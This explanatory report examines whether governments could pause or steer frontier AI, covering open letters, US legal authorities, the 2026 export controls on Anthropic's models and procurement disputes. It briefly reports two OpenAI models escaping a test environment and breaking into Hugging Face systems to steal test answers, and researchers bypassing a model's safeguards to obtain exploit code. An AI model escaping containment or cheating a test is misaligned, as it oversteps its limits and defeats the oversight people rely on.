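# Could a national government pause or steer frontier AI development?

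## What would it mean for a government to pause or steer frontier AI?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. As of December 2026, these include the newest versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A government would pause frontier AI by issuing a binding order that developers stop creating more capable models for a time. It would steer frontier AI by changing how developers build the models, how fast, or under what safeguards, while the work continues. Pacing, of which a pause is the strictest form, means controlling when developers create models above a given capability level. This definition follows *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

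### How developers make a frontier model

A finished model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that runs them. Training sets the weights. Developers feed the model text, code and other data, and the model predicts what comes next. An algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This first stage, called pretraining, is the most expensive and slowest part of the work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Developers then refine the model by training it on examples of good answers, or by giving it tasks such as programming problems and rewarding successful attempts. Researchers matter throughout because they find methods that produce more capable models from the same data and chips.

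Compute is the processing power behind AI, and engineers count it in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Pretraining needs many chips working at the same time. Each chip processes part of the data, and the chips must repeatedly combine their corrections to the model, so they usually sit close together on very fast links. Pretraining also requires too much arithmetic for a small machine. A run that takes three months on 100,000 chips would take 250 years on 100 chips.

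Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far fewer chips than training it. The weights no longer change, and one copy needs only enough chips to hold them in memory and compute each answer. In *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, Barnett (2026) writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) for training, but only a single cluster of a few GPUs to run. A company with millions of customers still fills whole data centres with inference because it runs many separate copies, but someone who steals the weights needs to run only one.

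Preventing a model from being trained is far easier than withdrawing it afterward. A large training run takes months and a great deal of hardware in known places. The weights of the top open models, which anyone may download, come to about one terabyte by Barnett's figure, which fits on an external hard drive. Once a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that every copy is gone. Many proposals for restraint therefore aim at training, often through a compute threshold (a number of training operations above which a legal rule applies).

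Few companies can afford such runs. The leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all of them American or American-owned. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that Chinese developers are rarely more than six to twelve months behind, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Most AI chips are in the United States too. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, and that a small number of factories produce virtually all the high-end chips. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* counts three monopolies in the supply chain: ASML of the Netherlands in the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC of Taiwan in manufacturing, and Nvidia of the United States in design. The claim about Nvidia is too strong, since Google also designs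 AI chips, but the supply chain still depends on a few companies.

### Four restrictions that people call a pause

Public debate uses the word "pause" loosely, for at least four measures.

One option is to block a release. The US government did something close to this in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, which forbid transfers of goods and technology to foreigners or require a license for them. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. An order of this sort keeps a model from customers, but the developer can go on working with it unless the order also covers internal use. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an internal test environment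 and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. One of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a ban on releases would not have applied to it.

A pause can also apply earlier, to training. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values). The delay was voluntary and covered only one company, and Anthropic's smaller research projects continued. A government could impose a much stricter rule. As a stopgap, AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training.

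Governments could also slow the research itself. The main worry about that research in 2026 is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model work on making future models more capable, and Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project uses the group's forecasting model to estimate the effects of these measures. He estimates that the six-week training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, and that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would set back the full automation of AI research by about two months. These numbers come from advocates of a much harder stop, the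 uncertainty around them is wide, and Lifland thinks the two or three days are somewhat too low. It is easier to believe that the training delay has the smaller effect than to trust the exact figures, because a company that postpones one big run does not lose much while its researchers and most of its chips stay busy.

Finally, a permanent ban prohibits a class of AI system indefinitely. The closest examples are two bills introduced in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, and the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill with the same aim in Britain. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses human abilities in nearly all domains, so a ban on it would not necessarily affect models already on sale. But lawmakers would have to define something that nobody has built yet, and opponents object that no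 precise threshold separates superintelligence from slightly less capable systems.

Of these measures, an order to stop training comes closest to a pause in the strict sense, provided it binds every frontier developer in the country and covers improvements made by later refinement. The pause is unilateral if no other country makes a matching commitment.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 letter

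The idea of a pause became widely known in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments", the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. The pause did not happen. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, wanted an indefinite halt instead. Bill Gates declined to sign because he did not think that asking one particular group to pause would solve the problem. His objection has held up best of the three, because the letter was addressed to competitors who each had reason to wait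 for the others.

Later that year the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did sign a one-sentence statement, which TIME printed in full, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not commit them to any specific action. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports over 50,000 signatures for the proposed prohibition.

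By 2026, some people inside AI companies had begun to treat restraint as a capacity that a society can have without using. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) calls this "capability restraint", the ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in his own name.

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026 asked the US government to help create that capacity by supporting an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. There were 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and 1,324 in a later count that Willison gives. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories did not ask anyone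 to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they do not want a pause.

So in three years the appeals had gone from asking companies to stop to asking a government for the means of stopping. The signatories' reason was that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the game theory term for this problem. All the companies might prefer a slower race, but whichever slows down first loses ground. Geoff Penington, a signatory from OpenAI, pointed out that a private agreement among the companies would also raise antitrust problems.

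The signatures can be given too much weight, since only a small share of employees signed. The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a rough count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which signatories make up 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. xAI was conspicuously missing.

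The companies' leaders went further in the autumn. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Amodei's November essay set out principles for a federal law.

### The main positions

People who want a pause now think that stopping too late would do far more harm than stopping too early. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of over-regulation minuscule by comparison, and she thinks a society that stopped would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the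 United States resume as slowly as the race allowed. He reasons that getting to very low risk would take many years of slowdown, which is longer than any American lead. PauseAI is less worried about the lead and argues that a ban in the United States alone would be enough at first, because China is "pretty far behind". If Amodei's estimate of the gap is right, that argument is hard to sustain for a pause of more than a few months, unless the pause also slowed Chinese developers.

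A second camp would prepare to pause and leave the decision for later. Many signatories of the July letter belong here, including Dean Ball of OpenAI, who does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it negligent to have no plan for one. Barnett argues that governments may lose the option, because as chips spread and training gets cheaper, they could find that they can no longer restrain AI at all. The steps that keep the option open demand relatively little today. Critics who want a pause now find this too mild. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused the letter's drafters of "softpedaling" the danger, when a bridge would be closed at once if engineers disagreed in the same way about its safety.

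In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for steering AI development without pausing it. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. He still wants to slow development, and he would let the government block the training or deployment of models that pose an unacceptable risk. OpenAI's leaders published a related idea on the same day. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, to be relaxed as confidence in safety grows, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

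Barnett argues that a state needs largely the same capabilities to steer or slow AI development as to halt it, at least if it wants high assurance that developers comply. A government that can inspect and forbid a single training run has much of what it needs to forbid them all. Advocates of steering and advocates of pausing disagree mostly about when to use that power.

The last camp would not restrain development and doubts that anyone should have the power to do so. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei has written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control the off switch, so the regulator becomes the single point of failure. He adds that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut out newcomers. This second complaint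 has some force, since the loudest calls for legislation come from leading firms, but it does not show that the risks are small. Suspicion has also come from abroad. China called the American campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

### Four tests of feasibility

When Amodei calls a pause infeasible and PauseAI calls it feasible, they may be answering different questions. A pause can be lawful but impossible to enforce, or well enforced at home but ineffective because a rival abroad continues development. Four tests distinguish these questions.

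1. **Can the state order it?** This is a matter of legal authority and of who holds it. AI Futures Project believes that the US government could require companies to pace development today with essentially no further preparation. Amodei is asking Congress for a new law.

2. **Can the state enforce it?** Anthropic's own delay illustrates the difficulty. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date and nobody outside will see the day when pretraining begins, according to the sceptical blog post Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A legal pause would need inspectors, or some other way to learn what the chips are doing.

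3. **Can the state keep it up?** Companies forgo revenue for as long as a pause lasts, and better methods keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires. The estimates that Barnett cites run from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction per year. He concludes that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need limits on research as well as on training.

4. **Would it reduce risk once rivals react?** Nolan describes a long-held belief that a pause would hand China an advantage. AI Futures Project replies that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The answer depends on how much of China's progress is borrowed, and on what its government does when it sees the United States stop.

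## Which powers does the US government already have over AI models?

Congress has not passed a statute for licensing frontier AI models or halting their training. An administration that wants to do either has to adapt a law meant for something else, such as wartime production or the export of sensitive goods. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memo from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that existing law cannot support a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier AI, though several statutes could support parts of one. Two years later, the Commerce Department used one of them, export control law, to take two of Anthropic's models off the market within a day.

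### Six powers and what they reach

The right-hand column below gives the institute's estimates of how likely the government was to use each power to oversee AI, not of whether a court would allow it.

| Power | What it mainly reaches | Likelihood of use, per the Institute for Law & AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Information; training and release only on a bold reading | Reasonably likely in some further form |
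| Export Administration Regulations | Release, and any access by foreigners | New uses likely |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Dealings with foreigners, including rented computing | Already in use in 2024 |
| Funding conditions | Training and release, at companies that take federal money | Reasonably likely |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Information; release, case by case | Unlikely for licensing, somewhat likely for information |
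| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Data centres, and so both training and release | Unlikely |

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence, a term that Congress has repeatedly widened. Section 705 lets the president require companies to provide information. President Biden apparently relied on it in 2023, when he ordered companies to report on how they trained their largest models, how they protected the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. President Trump rescinded that order in 2025. Officials would learn from such reports that a training run is under way, but section 705 gives them no power to stop it.

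Title I of the same act goes further, letting officials make a company fill government contracts before all others and "allocate" materials, services and facilities. The institute writes that the government could, in theory, reserve scarce AI chips for companies that meet its licensing rules, or order companies that don't to put other work ahead of dangerous frontier models. That would amount to a pause for those companies. But when the institute wrote, no administration had used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used the contract power in the ordinary way, to get masks and ventilators faster. An order to make less of something would reverse the act's usual purpose. The act also needs periodic renewal, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025.

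Section 708, a less prominent provision, may be more useful for a short slowdown. It lets the president approve a voluntary agreement among companies and gives them a defence against antitrust suits for carrying it out. One of the institute's examples is an agreement to pause or pace increases in the size of training runs. That would address the antitrust concern that Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised about a private deal, although every important developer would still have to sign.

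The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. It keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that require a license to export, in some cases only to certain countries. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export." BIS can bypass the slow process of public rulemaking and require a license for a particular transaction by privately sending a single company an "is informed" letter. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about selling certain chips to China and Russia.

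These rules have two large gaps for anyone who wants a pause. They generally exempt software that its maker has already published without restrictions, so they don't cover an open-weight model once it is online. They also don't apply when American citizens train a model in the United States for their own company's use, because nothing crosses a border and no foreigner sees it.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) also depends on a foreign connection. Once the president has declared an emergency that arises largely abroad, he may investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions involving a foreign country or national. The Biden administration used the act to propose requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any who might be training a powerful model for malicious cyber activity. So the act can cover training when a foreigner rents the computers.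 An administration might also use it to make American companies pass safety evaluations before selling AI services abroad, but IEEPA exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether this covers model weights.

The US government can impose funding conditions on AI developers through its contracts with them. The president may attach terms to federal purchases if they have a reasonably close connection with efficient procurement, and courts apply that test leniently. A contract could require certain safety practices during training, or forbid the contractor to release a model above a certain size until an auditor has certified it. A company can avoid these conditions by giving up federal money.

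The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue over unfair or deceptive business practices, including ones that are only likely to injure consumers. In data security settlements, it has required companies to accept outside audits, and in several cases it has made companies delete models built on illegally collected data. These cases set a precedent for a US agency forcing a company to destroy a trained model, though they concerned privacy. The FTC can also demand confidential business information for an industry study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. It has little experience with weapons or national security, and the institute reports the view that the agency's unfairness power would be an "awkward tool" in those areas.

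Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president, after proclaiming a war or national emergency, close or seize any device that emits radio waves within a very wide band and could serve as a navigational aid at more than five miles. Arguably, that describes most of the computers in a data centre. If a court accepted this reading, the section would be the most direct way to shut down a training run, because officials could take over the building. No president had ever used this power when the institute wrote.

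### Would the courts go along?

Two lawyers, Ball and Frazier, were much less hopeful in the spring of 2026. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) asks whether the president could force developers to submit models for vetting before release. It dismisses IEEPA and the Communications Act in two sentences, saying that using them this way would require stretched readings that courts would probably reject. It discusses the Defense Production Act at greater length but finds no clear basis there either. It argues that Title I is about getting things produced and that the information power exists so that officials can inspect a firm's books and find weak points in supply chains, so making developers hand over models for testing fits neither.

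The institute had called a similar objection, that the act concerns production and not restriction, "legally dubious". On reporting duties, both sides have some support. Section 705 is worded broadly, covering information obtained "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", but officials had used it mostly for one-time surveys of an industry, and an open-ended duty to report was new.

The two analyses disagree less than they appear to about stopping a training run. The institute deliberately included even "semi-plausible" powers and did not predict how lawsuits would end, whereas Ball and Frazier asked which powers would survive a legal challenge. Even the institute thought that using Title I to stop a training run would be unlikely and more aggressive than any previous use. Under either analysis, a president would probably find it easier to get information from AI developers than to make them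 follow orders, and would have no tested way to order a halt.

Ball and Frazier's shortlist left out export controls. The institute had considered whether BIS could tell a developer that its model would help terrorists or foreign states and forbid its public release. The institute saw the First Amendment as the main obstacle. BIS did something very similar five weeks after Ball and Frazier published.

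### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

The events that led to this began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company thought it too risky to distribute widely. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of companies and institutions, which used it to defend their own systems. Ball and Frazier report that Britain's AI Security Institute separately found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours.

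The White House then spent weeks on an executive order. In late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing, it postponed a draft nearly identical to the final order, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Officials had been fighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the testing should be. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to do two things.

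First, they had to build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and protects government networks, decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model would not be covered for being able to help design a pathogen or do the work of AI researchers.

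The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether a model still under development was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. As Axios reported at the time, the text gave no role to CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that had been testing models since the Biden administration.

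Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. That limit applies only to the section itself, and another provision preserves all the powers agencies already have by law, so the Commerce Department kept its export controls. Many readers nevertheless took the order as a promise that the government would not decide which models could be released.

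### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only the invited group of cyber defenders could use it.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the time and adds that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter from BIS. It required a license for any export, re-export or transfer of the two models, and it treated access by any foreign national anywhere as an export, including access by Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

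The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines in detail the two legal grounds that Lutnick's letter relied on. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. The letter, which Reuters obtained, described this risk, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026).

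The law firm Mayer Brown found that both grounds were new in this setting. Commerce had never treated an AI model as controlled technology. It had also told industry in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill then before Congress would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought BIS lacked it. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, while the letter covered all foreigners. The firm did accept that the risk had a factual basis, given the models' reported capabilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* similarly says that Commerce sends "is informed" letters about semiconductors fairly regularly but had never sent one this broad.

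A report from Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. A senior official gave Fox Business a different explanation, that Anthropic had responded recklessly to problems with the release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Commerce has published no technical evidence, so the only detailed account comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted.

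Access came back in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick explained that joint work on the risks had "yielded significant progress" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June, a third letter withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

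By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the third letter cites the company's commitments to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and that Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back. In its own post, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models, provide staff to work with the government's testers and set aside some of its computing power for their research. An order about two models had therefore given the government a say over later ones, which is steering as this report uses the term.

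### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to partners that the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time that the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

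OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it opened a preview to about 20 companies. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company confirmed that it was acting at the government's request but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". CAISI did further testing, although the executive order does not mention it, and officials gave what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as a green light. The models went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

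Nobody has produced a legal order in the OpenAI case. The company had other reasons to cooperate, and according to Axios it had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. Still, it had just seen what could happen to a competitor's models. At a House hearing in July, a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, what would make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that any developer tempted to skip the executive order's process now knows that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread (S&P Global, 2026).

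The voluntary framework was due at the start of August. On 3 August a White House official said it was complete but declined to reveal its contents. The benchmark and the threshold for covered models are classified. The Next Web noted that the White House kept the framework itself private even though it is not classified. Companies came to Washington on 4 August to review it. Fortune (2026) reported that those present agreed to the arrangement, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements. Both reports can be true if the companies agreed without signing anything.

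The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). People who described it for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that it covers only closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". A developer that publishes its model's weights therefore falls outside the review, although open-weight models are the only kind that nobody can recall after release.

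### Releases and training runs

The events of June showed that the US government can take a frontier model away from the public within a day by sending one company a letter, without a new law or a court order. AI Futures Project believes Washington could require pacing today with almost no preparation, which seems right for releases.

The case is much weaker evidence that Washington could stop training. Anthropic had finished both models before the letter arrived, and the letter named only those two. Nothing prevented the company's American staff from working on successors while the controls were in force. Anthropic launched another model, Claude Sonnet 5, on the day the controls ended.

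The part about foreign employees comes closest to affecting development. For two weeks, Anthropic could not lawfully let them use its two best models. If BIS applied the same rule to a model still in training, a company might suddenly lose part of its research staff, which could slow the work badly. The size of the slowdown is unknown because nobody has published an estimate of how those two weeks affected Anthropic. A company with enough American engineers could still continue development.

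The shutdown also happened partly because Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners at login. With that ability, it could have kept serving its American customers, and the letter would have given the government no grounds to object. Developers now have a strong commercial reason to build such checks, so the next order of this kind may make a model unavailable abroad but leave it on sale in the United States.

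To halt training directly, an administration would again have to rely on the allocation power or section 606(c). It could also ask companies to stop voluntarily. OpenAI accepted a delay of less than two weeks to a finished product, and Anthropic obeyed an order that it publicly disputed and negotiated an end to it in 18 days. Both could expect the restriction to end soon. A company told to leave its largest data centres idle for six months would have far more to lose by complying, and so more reason to sue.

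### Licensing without a licensing law

Critics object less to the government stopping a model than to how it did so. Adam Conner makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that regularly opposes the administration. Conner argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that officials now decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Companies comply because they have seen the penalty. Lutnick's wording supports Conner's argument. According to GovCon Wire, Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, even though section 3(c) of the executive order disclaims approval.

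Officials could use this kind of power for private ends. Conner imagines a White House that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but excludes the Democratic National Committee, or that delays one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family has invested go ahead. Officials might also demand changes to a model's outputs before allowing its release. Conner has no evidence that any of this has happened, but secrecy would keep outsiders from knowing if it did.

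The charge of retaliation has stronger support. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Just Security noted that some observers suspected the government of singling it out. Two weeks later, officials also acted on capability at OpenAI, a rival firm, which counts against that suspicion. But OpenAI received a request before launch, whereas Anthropic received a mandatory order after launch, even though it had spent weeks beforehand testing Fable's safeguards with the government. Conner concedes that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them.

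The procedure made such questions hard to answer. Kessler told the House committee that BIS had not put the letter through interagency review, because "is informed" letters do not need the State, Defense and Energy sign-off that license applications get. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in a post that Paubox quotes.

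Kessler's defence was that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security. He has a point about speed, since a public rule would have taken months, which would have been too long if the Amazon technique had been as dangerous as officials feared. But the need for speed justifies the first few days of secrecy much better than the months that followed.

Anthropic lost the use of its own product, but it still wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by statute and based on technical facts. Conner wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict a model. Conner also wants Congress to require disclosure and court review, and to have a chance to override the decision, whichever law the administration invokes.

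Disclosure would have made the most difference in June. If Commerce had published the letter and its technical findings, with any exploit details removed, outside experts could have checked whether weaker models really did the same thing. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, but they had to do so without seeing the government's evidence. There is a reason to keep the benchmark classified, since developers could train a model to score just under a known threshold, but that reason doesn't justify keeping the rest of the framework secret.

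Court review would have to be quick to matter. Anthropic did not wait for a court ruling. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Mayer Brown described the suit as still pending on 30 June, the day Lutnick withdrew the controls. An administration that can impose and remove a restriction within three weeks may never have to defend it in court. Congress is slower still, so an override would do little about an 18-day order. It would matter for a pause of many months, which would give both courts and Congress time to act.

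## How much leverage does a government have as a customer?

A government that buys AI can set conditions without passing a law or proving that a model is dangerous, though a company can avoid them by giving up the sales. A supplier's willingness to accept the conditions depends largely on how much the government spends and how many other customers would also leave if it did. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, provides evidence on both.

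### What a buyer can ask for

The simplest tool is the wording of the contract. If an agency puts the same clause into every contract, every competing supplier faces it. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract it uses to buy AI services.

A buyer can also demand security checks and tests. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in Anthropic's favour in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the checks the company went through to sell Claude to the military. The defence department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects. Before any new Claude model is used operationally, cloud providers and the department test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human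 responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

Approved-vendor lists multiply the effect of such checks, because a company's access to many agencies can depend on a single listing. In June 2025 Anthropic's Claude received approval under FedRAMP, the federal scheme that certifies cloud services, and in August the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, agreed to offer it to all three branches of government. When President Trump turned against Anthropic in February 2026, the GSA immediately suspended the company's models on its shared AI platform.

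Officials can ask for early access too, and a company that hopes for government business has a reason to grant it. Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it, and later gave government partners access. It did this while suing the same government, so future sales were probably not its only motive.

The harshest tool is exclusion, in which an agency stops buying from a supplier and bars its contractors from using that supplier's products in their government work.

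### Two forbidden uses

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, during talks about adding Claude to the department's GenAI.mil platform, officials told the company to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

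Amodei argued that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The department cared more about who decides how Claude is used. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that the concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, supports the military's position, arguing that commanders face operational uncertainty when the supplier of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful uses.

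That is a reasonable worry about AI suppliers in general, but these two clauses were a weak example of it. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the department typed into Claude, so a breach would have led to a contract dispute, not to Claude shutting down in battle.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that the two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business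 with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

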